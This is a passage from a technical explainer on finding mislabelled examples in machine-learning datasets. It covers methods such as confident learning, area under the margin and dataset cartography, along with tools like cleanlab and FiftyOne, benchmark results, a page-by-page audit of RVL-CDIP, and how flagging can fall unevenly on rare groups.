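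Common safeguards against overfitting help less than one might expect. Even with them turned on, Inception matched about 90% of the random ImageNet labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) had more success with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, they found that well-tuned dropout made noise harder to memorise without harming performance on real data.

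Two common ways to avoid this problem are to score each image with a model that has never trained on it, and to record the scores during training, before the network has memorised much.

### Confident learning

Northcutt and colleagues' method, confident learning, uses out-of-sample predictions. It works as follows:

1. Get out-of-sample probabilities for every image by cross-validation, with the data in four parts.
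2. For each class j, compute a threshold tⱼ, which is the average self-confidence of all images with the recorded label j.
3. For each image, find the classes whose probability is at or above their threshold. The most probable of these is the image's likely class. If no class reaches its threshold, the image has no likely class.
4. Count the images for each combination of recorded and likely class. Northcutt and colleagues call this table the confident joint.

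Suppose a dataset contains only cats and dogs, and the thresholds are 0.8 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog". Two images have the label "cat". The first gets 0.75 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat", so it passes the dog threshold and the method flags it. The second gets 0.55 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat". The model predicts "dog" for both, so a plain list of disagreements between label and prediction would include both. But the second image's "dog" score is below 0.7, the average "dog" score for images with that label, and its "cat" score is below 0.8, so the method doesn't count it anywhere.

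The thresholds adjust for classes that tend to get high or low probabilities. If the model is overconfident about dogs, the dog threshold rises too, so the method depends less on good calibration than a fixed cut-off would. The adjustment can also lead the method to choose a class other than the model's top prediction. Suppose there were a third class, "fox", with a threshold of 0.3. An image labelled "cat" that gets 0.65 for "cat" and 0.35 for "fox" would count as a likely fox, because 0.65 is below the cat threshold and 0.35 is above the fox threshold. This is useful if the model gives rare classes too little probability, but it can also flag an image whose label matches the model's prediction.

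For the cats and dogs, the counts might look like this:

| Recorded label | Images | Likely cat | Likely dog | No likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1,000 | 720 | 80 | 200 |
| Dog | 600 | 20 | 460 | 120 |

Some of the images without a likely class may also be mislabelled. To estimate the total number of errors, Northcutt and colleagues scale each row up to its full number of images. Only 800 of the 1,000 "cats" were counted, so the estimate of mislabelled "cats" rises from 80 to 100, and that of mislabelled "dogs" from 20 to 25. This assumes that errors are equally common among counted and uncounted images, which is doubtful because the model is least confident about the uncounted ones.

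The paper compares five rules for deciding which images to remove:

- **Disagreement:** every image whose most probable class differs from its label. This is the baseline.
- **Confident joint:** every image whose likely class differs from its label, here 80 "cats" and 20 "dogs".
- **Prune by class:** in each class, as many images as the estimated number of errors, starting with the lowest self-confidence. Here that means 100 "cats" and 25 "dogs".
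- **Prune by noise rate:** for each pair of recorded and likely class, the estimated number of images, starting with those where the likely class's probability exceeds the recorded class's by most.
- **Both:** only the images that pruning by class and pruning by noise rate both select.

With two classes, pruning by class and pruning by noise rate select the same images, because the two probabilities add up to 1. With more classes, the selections can differ. The choice of rule could also change whether the borderline image above is removed. Only 80 "cats" pass the dog threshold, but pruning by class removes 100, so the other 20 come from the images without a likely class. The image with 0.45 for "cat" could be among them.

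After pruning, the builder trains a new model on the remaining images and gives more weight to classes that lost many. In the example, the table implies that 675 images really show dogs. Of these, 575 remain, so each gets a weight of 675/575, or about 1.17.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a label error depends only on the true class, not on the individual image. Under this assumption, Northcutt and colleagues prove that the confident joint can identify the label errors exactly. In the most general version of the theorem, every predicted probability may be off, as long as it stays on the correct side of its threshold. Each label must also be more common among images of its own class than among images of any other. The result therefore depends on the model's probabilities, and a builder who doesn't know the true labels can't check whether they meet the condition.

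Real errors can easily violate the assumption. For example, annotators are probably more likely to label a kitchen "dining room" if there is a dining table in it. Cross-validation also doesn't protect against consistent errors, because a model that learns a mistake from three quarters of the data will make the same mistake on the remaining quarter.

Training takes most of the method's computing time, and the counting adds little. Four runs, each on three quarters of the data, take about as long as three ordinary runs. With k parts, training takes about as long as k − 1 ordinary runs.

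### Area under the margin

Recording scores during training avoids the extra runs and relies on the order in which networks learn examples. Arpit and colleagues trained a small network for one epoch (one pass through the training set) from each of 100 random starting points. The networks consistently got many real examples right and others wrong, so some examples are easier than others. When random noise replaced the images, the differences between examples looked like chance.

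The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) uses gradients to explain why a network learns some images before others. Images that share a pattern produce gradients that point in the same direction, so the network learns the pattern early. Gradients from wrong labels conflict and largely cancel out, so the network fits those labels later. Atypical images with correct labels also have conflicting gradients, so an image that the network learns late may be mislabelled or just unusual.

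The table below shows how scores might change during training for three invented images labeled "kitchen". The classifier has only two classes, "kitchen" and "dining room", so the margin determines the self-confidence.

| Image | Score | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical kitchen | Margin | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | |
| | Self-confidence | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
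| Kitchen with stools | Margin | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | |
| | Self-confidence | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Dining room (wrong label) | Margin | −2.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | |
| | Self-confidence | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

After the fourth epoch, the kitchen with stools and the mislabelled dining room have the same self-confidence, so sorting by final loss can't separate them, but their averages over the four epochs differ.

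Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, use the average margin. If z(t) stands for the raw scores after epoch t, y for the recorded label and T for the number of epochs, the area under the margin (AUM) is:

AUM = (1/T) Σₜ [z_y(t) − highest other z(t)]

The score reflects two opposing effects. Training on the mislabelled dining room pushes the network's prediction for that image towards "kitchen", while training on similar, correctly labelled dining rooms pushes it towards "dining room". The second effect is stronger for most of the training. Averaging matters because individual margins fluctuate. In one of Pleiss and colleagues' runs, the margins of a correctly labelled and a mislabelled image crossed several times, but their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs.

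The builder still needs a cut-off, and zero isn't a good one. When Pleiss and colleagues gave 40% of the images in CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) random wrong labels, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images also had a negative AUM. Their solution is to plant errors on purpose:

1. With N images in c classes, pick N/(c + 1) images at random and move them to a new class that doesn't exist. For 6,000 photographs of five rooms, that is 1,000 images.
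2. Train the network with the extra class, and stop before the first drop in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), which in most training schedules comes about halfway through.
3. Take the 99th percentile of the planted images' AUMs as the cut-off, and flag every other image at or below it.
4. Repeat with a different planted set, so that the images from the first set get a verdict too.

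The planted images share nothing that would justify the new class, so the network can only learn their labels by memorising them. If the planted images gave a cut-off of −0.3 in the example, the procedure would flag the dining room and keep the kitchen with stools. Using a new class also avoids accidentally correcting an error, which could happen with a random label from the existing classes.

Stopping early also affects the AUM, since without the fourth epoch the dining room's would be −2.0 instead of −1.0. With early stopping, the two runs together take about as much compute as one normal training run. With few classes, though, the planted set takes up a lot of the data. In a two-class problem, a third of the images would carry the false label in each run.

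AUM works best when errors are scattered over many classes. If 40% of birds are labelled "dog", the network learns to give birds a probability of about 60% for "bird" and 40% for "dog". The mislabelled birds then have much higher margins than the planted images, so the method misses many of them. Pleiss and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by giving some images of each class the label of the next class. When 20% of the labels were wrong, removing the flagged images cut the test error from 23.7% to 10.3%, close to the 9.2% of a network trained only on the correctly labelled images. When 40% were wrong, removing the flagged images cut the error only from 43.7% to 41.3%.

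Systematic error between two classes can come close to this level, although Pleiss and colleagues suspect that such heavy error is uncommon in practice, and they may be right about whole datasets. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 ImageNet images labeled "projectile" are actually missiles. That would be about half of the class, since ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class.

### Dataset cartography

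Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record self-confidence instead of the margin, and use its spread as well as its mean. With p(t) for the self-confidence after epoch t and E epochs in total:

μ = (1/E) Σₜ p(t)

σ = √[(1/E) Σₜ (p(t) − μ)²]

The paper calls the mean μ "confidence" and the spread σ "variability", and plots every example by both. Most examples have a high mean and a small spread, and the paper calls these "easy-to-learn". Those with a low mean and a small spread are "hard-to-learn", and those with a large spread are "ambiguous". These names describe the model's behaviour, so a "hard-to-learn" example may be labelled correctly or incorrectly, and an "ambiguous" one may be clear to a person.

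The method needs a single ordinary training run, so it adds almost no computation if the builder is training the model anyway. It has no formal model of label noise, but it assumes that the network doesn't fit wrong labels for most of the run. This assumption matters for the mislabelled dining room, which has a low mean but also the largest spread of the three, because the network memorised it in the fourth epoch. Over the first three epochs its mean would be 0.15 and its spread 0.09, which would put it in the hard-to-learn corner. The length of training can therefore determine which group an error is placed in.

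Swayamdipta and colleagues tested the idea on WinoGrande, a text dataset in which the model must choose the right word to fill a gap in a sentence. They flipped 1% of the labels and retrained the model. The flipped examples moved towards lower mean confidence and, to some extent, larger spreads. A simple classifier that used only the mean separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly, while one that used only the spread did much worse.

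The perfect score probably overstates how well the classifier detects real errors. The researchers flipped labels only on examples that had been easy to learn, to avoid ones that were already wrong, and wrong labels on such examples are especially conspicuous. When they applied the classifier to the original WinoGrande labels and rechecked examples by hand, 67% of the flagged ones were mislabelled or ambiguous.

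The low-scoring group also contains useful examples. A model trained only on the third of WinoGrande with the lowest mean confidence scored 87.2% on a separately collected test, while a model trained on the full dataset scored 86.0%. On WinoGrande's own validation set, the first model scored lower than the second, 77.9% against 79.7%.

The scores also vary between runs. On WinoGrande, the average correlation between runs with different random starting points was at least 0.75 for both measures. A different network design may also put the same example in a different group. AUM rankings seem more stable. Pleiss and colleagues report a rank correlation of 98% across network designs, but they used different data and a different measure of correlation.

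### Training that resists wrong labels

All three methods work better if the network doesn't fit the wrong labels. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, try to prevent this by changing the loss. With the standard loss, the gradient for the recorded label's raw score is −0.95 for an image with a self-confidence of 0.05 and −0.10 for one at 0.90. The standard loss therefore pushes the network hardest to fit the labels that are most likely to be wrong.

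The paper tests two alternatives, where p is the self-confidence:

- **Blurry Loss:** −p^γ ln p. The extra factor p^γ shrinks the loss when p is small. Below p = e^(−1/γ), which is about 0.14 for γ = 0.5, the gradient changes sign and training pushes the network away from the recorded label.
- **Piecewise-zero Loss:** 0 if p is at or below a cut-off c, and the standard loss −ln p otherwise. Training ignores images below the cut-off.

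Pellegrino and colleagues start training with the standard loss, for one epoch in the case of Piecewise-zero Loss, because an untrained network's probabilities are uninformative. Without this step, a high cut-off could exclude many correctly labelled images before the network had learned anything.

In the kitchen example, a cut-off of 0.10 would exclude the mislabelled dining room after the second epoch, when its self-confidence is 0.05. Other dining rooms would still influence its scores, and its self-confidence would probably not jump to 0.88. The self-confidence of the kitchen with stools never falls below 0.27, so the network would keep learning from it. But a correctly labelled image that started at 0.05 would also be excluded. The new losses use only self-confidence, so they separate hard examples from label errors only when the errors score lower.

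Pellegrino and colleagues planted random errors in standard datasets and searched for them with confident learning. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are errors) and recall (the share of errors that the method flags).

| Dataset | Labels wrong | Standard loss | Generalized cross-entropy | Blurry | Piecewise-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
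| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.740 | 0.773 | 0.787 | 0.794 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 0.769 | 0.909 | 0.912 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 0.503 | 0.485 | 0.507 | 0.510 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 0.712 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.801 |

The new losses improve greatly on the standard loss when many labels are wrong, but generalized cross-entropy, an older robust loss, achieves nearly the same improvement. With 10% wrong labels in CIFAR-100, the new losses barely help, and focal loss does slightly better, at 0.520, even though it does the opposite and emphasises difficult images.

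The comparison also gives the new losses an advantage. Pellegrino and colleagues tried a range of values for γ and c and reported the best result for each dataset and error rate, but they ran the older robust losses at their recommended settings. The best cut-off varied from 0.005 to 0.10. A builder couldn't find it the same way without knowing which labels were wrong, so leads of a few thousandths should be given little weight.

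The new losses also scored higher on versions of CIFAR whose errors came from human annotators, though in one of these tests the difference was small (0.745 against 0.741). These results are still useful evidence, because human errors are less evenly distributed than errors added at random.

With AUM, Piecewise-zero Loss raised the F1 score on CIFAR-100 from 0.745 to 0.882 when 10% of the labels were wrong, but lowered it from 0.920 to 0.886 when 40% were wrong. AUM did much better than confident learning on this dataset, but the two methods used different networks and training schedules. For confident learning, the researchers briefly fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, which took about ten minutes per setting. For AUM, they trained a smaller network for 150 epochs, which took about two and a half hours. In practice, the choice of network can affect computing time more than the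 number of runs does.

### The scores in cleanlab and FiftyOne

Northcutt and colleagues released confident learning as an open-source package called cleanlab. Its main function takes the recorded labels and a table of predicted probabilities, and returns the suspect examples. The documentation, Cleanlab's *filter*, lists pruning by noise rate as the default rule. The paper's default was the confident joint, so someone who runs the software with its default settings may get a different list from the one the paper describes. Users can also choose the other rules or simple cut-offs by self-confidence or margin, and can use another setting to shorten the list if they don't have time to review all of it.

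Cleanlab can sort the suspects by three scores:

- self-confidence
- normalized margin, which is the probability of the recorded label minus the highest other probability
- the entropy of the probabilities (a measure of how evenly they are spread) divided by self-confidence

The choice affects which images a reviewer sees first. In the three-room example from the first section, raising the score for "living room" makes the kitchen more suspicious by self-confidence but doesn't change its raw-score margin. Its normalized margin rises from −0.42 to −0.28, which makes it less suspicious by that measure.

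The documentation encourages users to supply out-of-sample probabilities from cross-validation. But the function receives only a table of numbers, so it will still return a list if the probabilities come from a model's own training images, though that list may be very poor.

FiftyOne, Voxel51's tool for browsing and checking image datasets, offers two scores, "mistakenness" and "hardness". The reference page *fiftyone.brain* describes mistakenness as the likelihood that a label is wrong, judged from the model's prediction. Users can base it on confidence, the default, or on raw scores, which the page says usually work better. Hardness measures how uncertain the prediction is and doesn't involve the recorded label. An image labelled "cat" that the model confidently calls a ship should therefore have high mistakenness and low hardness. *FiftyOne Brain* also recommends hardness for choosing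 which unlabelled images to annotate.

Mistakenness doesn't isolate label errors either. According to the reference page, it also picks up unusually hard samples. Voxel51's tutorial *Finding Classification Mistakes with FiftyOne* shows this on CIFAR-10. It corrupts 10% of the test labels and applies an existing model to 1,000 of the images, 86 of which have corrupted labels. The two images with the highest mistakenness are planted errors, but the third, with a score of 0.965, still has its original label, "cat". The model's raw scores imply about 99% confidence in "ship". The tutorial doesn't say whether the label or the model is wrong, and someone would have to look at the image to find out.

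Another tutorial, Voxel51's *Evaluating a Classifier with FiftyOne*, trains a model to detect malaria in images of blood cells, then uses the same model to look for wrong labels in its training images. This simple procedure fails when the model has memorised the labels. It seems to have been safe here, because the model misclassified 3.9% of the training images and 3.4% of the validation images, so it can't have memorised many labels. Anyone who uses the procedure can compare the same two error rates. If the training error is close to zero but the validation error is not, there is reason to distrust the list of suspect images.

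The tutorial's writer looked through the top of the list and thought many of the cells labelled as infected were healthy, but admitted to not being an expert in medical imaging. An expert would have to decide which of those labels to change.

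## How many wrong labels confidence finds

To count the label errors a method misses, researchers need to know which labels are wrong. In a benchmark, they corrupt labels on purpose or use a dataset that people have re-annotated, then count how many of the known errors each method catches. In an audit, people review a real dataset example by example, and researchers compare the reviewers' findings with the labels the method flagged. Confidence-based methods do well in many benchmarks, but they missed most of the errors in a large audit of scanned documents.

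### Benchmarks with known errors

The methods in the previous section are hard to compare because each has its own rule for how many examples to flag. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) has every method flag the same number of examples and scores each by the share of wrong labels it misses. If 9% of a dataset's labels are wrong, each method flags 9% of the examples, and random guessing misses 91% of the errors. Because there are always as many flags as errors, a method that misses a quarter of the errors also puts a quarter of its flags on correct labels.

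The table shows the share of errors missed. The last column is for a new combination, which averages an image's probabilities over all epochs and then computes the margin from those averages.

| Dataset | Labels wrong | Final loss | Confident learning (cleanlab's default rule) | Average margin (as in AUM) | Mean self-confidence (as in cartography) | Margin of mean probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
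| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20% | 9% | 15% | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| CIFAR-100, each class confused with one other | 20% | 49% | 38% | 22% | 41% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10N, milder human errors | 9% | 34% | 42% | 24% | 25% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst human errors | 40% | 16% | 21% | 13% | 15% | 13% |
| Clothing1M, real errors | 38% | 32% | 38% | 29% | 32% | 28% |
| Food-101N, labels from web searches | 19% | 44% | 60% | 38% | 33% | 35% |

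When the errors are random, every method finds most of them. When all the wrong labels in a class go to one other class, sorting by final loss misses half, even though the error rate is the same 20%. Methods that use the margin do better here, probably because the margin compares the recorded label with the highest-scoring other label. The new combination is at or near the top in all 17 of the benchmark's settings, which include seven non-image datasets, but it misses between 13% and 35% of the errors that came from people or web searches.

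Cross-validation usually made the results worse. On CIFAR-100 with paired classes, the average margin missed 22% of the errors when Pickler and colleagues recorded it during training, but 35% when they used out-of-sample predictions. They suggest that each model in cross-validation has less data to learn from, and that scores from different models may not be comparable. The result is consistent with the advice to avoid scores from a model that has memorised its labels, because they chose the length of training by validation accuracy and most of their networks stopped before memorising much.

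Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained networks well past that point, until they had fitted nearly all the wrong labels. Their main measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots errors caught against false alarms as the cut-off changes. It equals the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen wrongly labelled image a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

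On the worst human labels of CIFAR-10N, the AUC for detecting wrong labels from the network's loss fell from 0.980 after two epochs to 0.757 by the end of training. Confident learning, which used four extra networks for out-of-sample predictions, had an AUC of 0.967 on these labels and between 0.967 and 0.998 across the five CIFAR-10 settings with random or human errors.

The lists of flagged images were less complete than such a high AUC suggests. The table below includes the share of errors found, calculated as the share of images flagged times the share of flags that are right, divided by the share of labels that are wrong.

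| Labels | Wrong | Flagged by confident learning | Flags that are right | Errors found | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20.3% | 20.5% | 96% | 97% | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10N, milder human errors | 8.3% | 5.8% | 92% | 64% | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst human errors | 39.4% | 34.3% | 93% | 81% | 0.967 |
| Food-101N, labels from web searches | 19.2% | 19.8% | 46% | 48% | 0.891 |
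| CIFAR-10, errors between similar classes | 20.1% | 17.4% | 77% | 67% | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-100, errors between similar classes | 39.9% | 47.4% | 56% | 67% | 0.691 |

With the milder human errors, confident learning ranks the images almost perfectly, but its default rule stops too early and misses a third of the errors. On Food-101N, it estimates an error rate of 19.8%, close to the actual 19.2%, yet more than half of the images it flags are correctly labeled. An accurate estimate of how many labels are wrong is therefore not evidence that the method has identified which ones are wrong.

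The last two rows are closest to the mistakes people make. Li, Fan and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in certain classes to a similar class, for example from "truck" to "automobile" or from "deer" to "horse". On CIFAR-100, the AUC was 0.691 with these errors, compared with 0.967 with random errors at a 60% rate.

Their own method, the label-swap audit, did better on these errors, with AUCs of 0.992 and 0.935. It needs only the trained network. For each image, it computes the gradient, which describes how training on that image would change the network's weights, and keeps only the relative sizes of the changes. Once the network has learned a wrong label, the gradient is smaller, but much of this pattern remains. The audit then swaps the label for the class whose average pattern is most similar, recomputes the image's pattern with the new label, and flags the image if it fits the new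 class better than it fitted the old one. On other kinds of errors, the audit ranked images about as well as confident learning did. It checked 5,000 images in 14 seconds, while confident learning needed about 23 minutes of extra training. But the average patterns come from the recorded labels, so the audit also assumes that most labels in a class are right.

That assumption can fail. In one of Clothing1M's 14 classes, 1,185 labels were wrong and 149 were right. Pickler and colleagues report that most of the methods they tested did no better than chance on that class.

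### A page-by-page review of RVL-CDIP

RVL-CDIP is a standard dataset for sorting scanned documents into 16 categories, such as letters, memos and invoices. Its 400,000 pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, seven student volunteers inspected every page over about two years, and the project lead reviewed each label they rejected or were unsure about. They found that 10.5% of all labels were wrong. In the test set of 40,000 pages, 4,317 labels were wrong and another 402 remained uncertain, together 11.8% of the set.

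The audit then ran confident learning on the test set with eleven models. The models were trained on the training set, so their predictions were out-of-sample.

| | Human review | Confident learning (range over eleven models) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels estimated to be wrong | 11.8% | 2.0–6.0% |
| Pages flagged | | 2.2–6.6% |
| Flags that the review confirms | | 40–57% |
| Wrong or uncertain labels found | | 10.5–22.8% |

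The flags are still much better than a random sample, in which only 11.8% of the labels would be wrong. Someone who wanted to find a few hundred errors quickly could use them. But the estimated error rate is too low by a factor of two to six, and anyone who corrected only the flagged pages would miss more than three quarters of the errors.

Even if a reviewer checked the 4,719 most suspicious pages, as many as there are bad labels, 60% to 66% of the bad labels would remain. Pickler and colleagues used the same measure, and confident learning's default rule missed 21% to 60% of the bad labels in their datasets with real errors. The simplest rule tested in the audit flags every page where the model's prediction differs from the label. It found 23.5% to 38.4% of the bad labels, with roughly the same share of false flags as confident learning, so confident learning's thresholds brought no clear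 benefit here.

More accurate models didn't produce better lists of suspected label errors. LayoutLMv3, which uses the page's image, text and layout, was the most accurate of the eleven models at predicting the recorded labels, but it found the smallest share of the errors, 10.5%.

The 11.8% figure depends partly on how an error is defined. RVL-CDIP's creators never published definitions of the categories, so the reviewers wrote their own, and they admit that the line between letters and memos is often unclear. On a sample of 1,500 pages, their agreement was 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the wrong labels have no correct replacement, because 2,511 of the test pages fit none of the 16 categories. Even among the 1,166 pages that clearly belong in a different category, confident learning found only 11% to 26%.

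### Why a model agrees with consistent errors

Even out-of-sample predictions tend to agree with a labeling mistake if the model has learned it as a rule. Suppose 1,000 training pages are memos on headed paper. If 200 of them have random labels from the other 15 categories, a well-calibrated model gives such a page a probability of 0.8 for "memo" and about 0.013 for each alternative, so the wrong labels stand out. If whoever indexed the archive instead labeled 800 of the memos "letter", the model learns to give a new one 0.8 for "letter" and 0.2 for "memo", and the method is more likely to flag the 200 correct labels than the 800 wrong ones.

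Many of RVL-CDIP's label errors are of this kind. The reviewers moved 3,878 "letters" to another category, and 84% of these are memos. Of the relabelled "invoices", 87% are budgets. "Letter" has the highest rate of bad labels in the test set, at 30.7%, but confident learning flagged only 5.6% of its pages. On mislabelled pages with a clear correct category, LayoutLMv3 predicted the original wrong label 76% of the time and the correct one 16% of the time.

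The clearest example is a placeholder page that reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". It isn't an advertisement, but most copies in the dataset are labeled as one. All 45 classifiers trained on the original labels in the audit predicted "advertisement" for all 54 copies in the test set. For 43 copies, the prediction matched the label, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error. The other 11 had a different wrong label, which a method that replaced labels with predictions would have changed to "advertisement", also wrong.

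Learned conventions explain these results better than repeated pages do, though the audit didn't test this by changing the training labels one convention at a time. More than a third of RVL-CDIP's test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set, and a model might repeat the duplicate's label. But confident learning doesn't do worst in the categories with the most duplicates. It found 36% of the bad labels among specifications, where 82% of the pages have a near-duplicate, and only 5% among emails, where 7% do.

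Studies of medical photographs and handwriting provide two further tests of this explanation. If it is right, confidence should miss wrong labels when annotators make the same mistake in similar images, and find them when the errors are unrelated.

Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, studied SkinCon, a set of skin photographs with labels for visible signs such as redness. Redness is harder to see on dark skin. Among photographs of the same disease, the odds that annotators had marked redness were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. For example, if they marked redness in half the photographs of light skin, they would have marked it in about 15% of the photographs of dark skin. A model trained on these labels, without skin tone as an input, reproduced most of the difference on new images, with an odds ratio of 0.25.

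To find missed redness, the researchers looked for images marked "absent" whose dermatologist-reviewed captions mentioned it. They then tested how well two scores could pick out these images. Self-confidence from confident learning reached an AUC of 0.633, and a version of AUM reached 0.646. A baseline that ignored the image and used only how often annotators mark redness for that disease reached 0.723. On dark skin, self-confidence scored 0.474, no better than guessing, but this figure is based on only 37 possible omissions.

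This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The dermatologists worked from the same photographs and may have missed the same faint signs, or may have mentioned redness because they expected it with that disease. There were too few images to tell clearly from the captions whether annotators had missed redness more often on dark skin. Self-confidence fell short of the baseline on light skin too (0.660 against 0.760), so the difficulty isn't limited to dark skin.

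The handwriting results are much better. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework* (Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues, 2026) trained models to transcribe lines of handwriting in Arabic script and ranked the lines by how many characters of the model's transcription differed from the recorded text. Like confidence, this score measures disagreement between a trained model and a label. Reviewers confirmed errors in 68% to 90% of the 50 most suspicious lines in each part of the three datasets with enough flags to judge.

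Most errors in the Pashto dataset were incorrect transcriptions or rotated lines, which give the model few consistent patterns to learn. The researchers caught all 72 known errors in the test set by reviewing every line where the model and the label disagreed on more than 25% of the characters. In a set of West African manuscripts, the same cut-off missed 29 of 86 errors. Most of the missed errors were lines in the wrong script, mainly isolated numerals, which the researchers count as errors because the dataset is meant to contain Arabic script. The model had learned to read the numerals, so it agreed with their labels. As with the placeholder page, disagreement with the label can't show whether an example belongs in the dataset.

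### Which correct labels end up on the list

Even a good detector produces many false flags when errors are rare. Suppose 3% of the labels in a set of 100,000 images are wrong, and a method catches 80% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of the correct labels:

| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Correct label | 97,000 | 4,850 |
| Total | 100,000 | 7,250 |

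Of the 7,250 flagged images, 2,400 (33%) have a wrong label. If the scores of correctly and wrongly labeled images follow bell curves of equal width, the rates at which the method flags each group correspond to an AUC of about 0.96, close to confident learning's result on the worst labels of CIFAR-10N. But 40% of those labels are wrong, and at that error rate about 91% of the method's flags would be correct. Builders whose data has few errors should therefore expect a larger share of false flags than such benchmarks suggest.

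Whether the false flags matter depends on how the list is used. If a person checks it, reviewing 7,250 images to find 2,400 errors is far less work than reviewing all 100,000. If a program deletes every image on it, the share of wrong labels falls from 3% to about 0.6%, but 4,850 correctly labeled images are lost. False flags aren't random, so deleting these images could do more harm than losing a random 5% of the correctly labeled ones, which would probably do little.

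Hard examples are among those at risk of being wrongly flagged. In the West African manuscripts, the 25% cut-off flagged 99 test lines, of which 42 were valid. Across the datasets, Al-azzawi and colleagues found that wrongly flagged lines often contained numbers or symbols that were rare in the training data, or had faint writing, overlapping strokes or many small marks above and below the letters. For the West African manuscripts, a stricter cut-off of 50% raised the share of correct flags from 58% to 87%, but lowered the share of errors found from 66% to 52%.

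Rare groups are at risk for the same reason, and the overall false-alarm rate can hide this. In the example above, suppose 1,000 of the correctly labelled images show a rare group, and the method wrongly flags 40% of them. The overall false-alarm rate could still be 5% if the rate for the other correctly labelled images were 4.6%, but automatic deletion would remove 400 of the rare group's images.

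In the skin photographs, cleanlab's default settings flagged "redness present" about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, and "redness absent" only about half as often. Accepting these suggestions would remove redness labels mainly from dark skin and add them mainly to light skin, which would widen the gap already in the annotators' labels. The study doesn't show which individual flags were wrong. But an annotator who labeled redness on dark skin may well have noticed a sign that others overlooked, so these labels would be poor candidates for automatic deletion.

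The total number of flags didn't show this problem because the two opposite trends partly cancelled out. With both kinds of label combined, redness was flagged only 1.3 to 1.5 times as often on dark skin, a difference that was not statistically significant. Comparing flags by group helps only if one also separates flags that would add a label from flags that would remove one.

### Second models as label checkers

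Using a second model can reduce false flags. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the confidence of two highly accurate ImageNet models and flags an image only if both confidently predict a class other than its label. Lowering the required confidence flags more images, but a smaller share of them are real errors, so a builder can choose a threshold that suits the time available for checking.

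Annotators checked a random sample of 1,000 flagged images. The two-model method and confident learning flagged more than 1,200 of the same images. The two-model method alone flagged another 994, and confident learning alone flagged another 82. Based on the annotators' checks, 66.5% of the 994 and 53.7% of the 82 had faulty labels. The two-model method was also more precise when both lists were the same length.

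Some of these faults are matters of interpretation, since the error categories include pictures of several objects and labels that are too broad or too narrow. The annotators also saw the models' predictions next to the recorded label, which may have influenced their judgement. For text benchmarks, where checking by hand was too expensive, Hao and colleagues used GPT-4o's answers instead. The text results therefore show how often models agree with one another, which is weaker evidence that a label is wrong than a human check.

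A second model is a weaker check if both models have learned the same mistakes. Two ImageNet models trained on the same labels may share many mistakes, just as all 45 RVL-CDIP classifiers classified the placeholder page as an advertisement. A model that was not trained on the dataset's labels would be a more independent check. Vision-language models, which learn to connect images with text, can compare a picture with the class names. Pickler and colleagues mention several detectors of this kind but left them out of the benchmark because they rely on outside models.

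The RVL-CDIP audit allows a rough estimate of how such a check would perform. Jev 1.13, one of the models tested, chooses from a list of options and was not trained on the dataset. Given only the page image and the category names, it matched 72.1% of the test labels, and 79.0% of those that the reviewers had accepted. Its answers therefore differed from about 11,160 labels, of which about 3,750 were wrong or uncertain. Checking those 11,160 labels would have found about 79% of all the wrong or uncertain ones, compared with 23.5% to 38.4% for models trained on the dataset.

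However, two thirds of its flags would be false, and a reviewer would have to look at 28% of the test set. A more accurate outside model would shorten the reviewer's list, but it might also have learned its own conventions about what counts as a letter or a memo.

The outside model can find errors that another method missed only if it searches the whole dataset. If it only checks the labels that method flagged, all it can do is remove false flags. On RVL-CDIP, confident learning flagged at most 23% of the bad labels, so even a perfect checker would have left at least 77% of them in the dataset.

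### Whether cleaning improved the retrained model

Cleaning greatly improves accuracy on benchmarks with many wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues removed the images their label-swap audit flagged and retrained the network. Test accuracy rose in all 22 settings with wrong labels, by 11.6 percentage points on average and by up to 47 points when 60% of the labels were random. Removing the same number of images at random changed accuracy by less than two points, so the gain came from choosing the right images. On data without added errors, removing the flagged images changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points.

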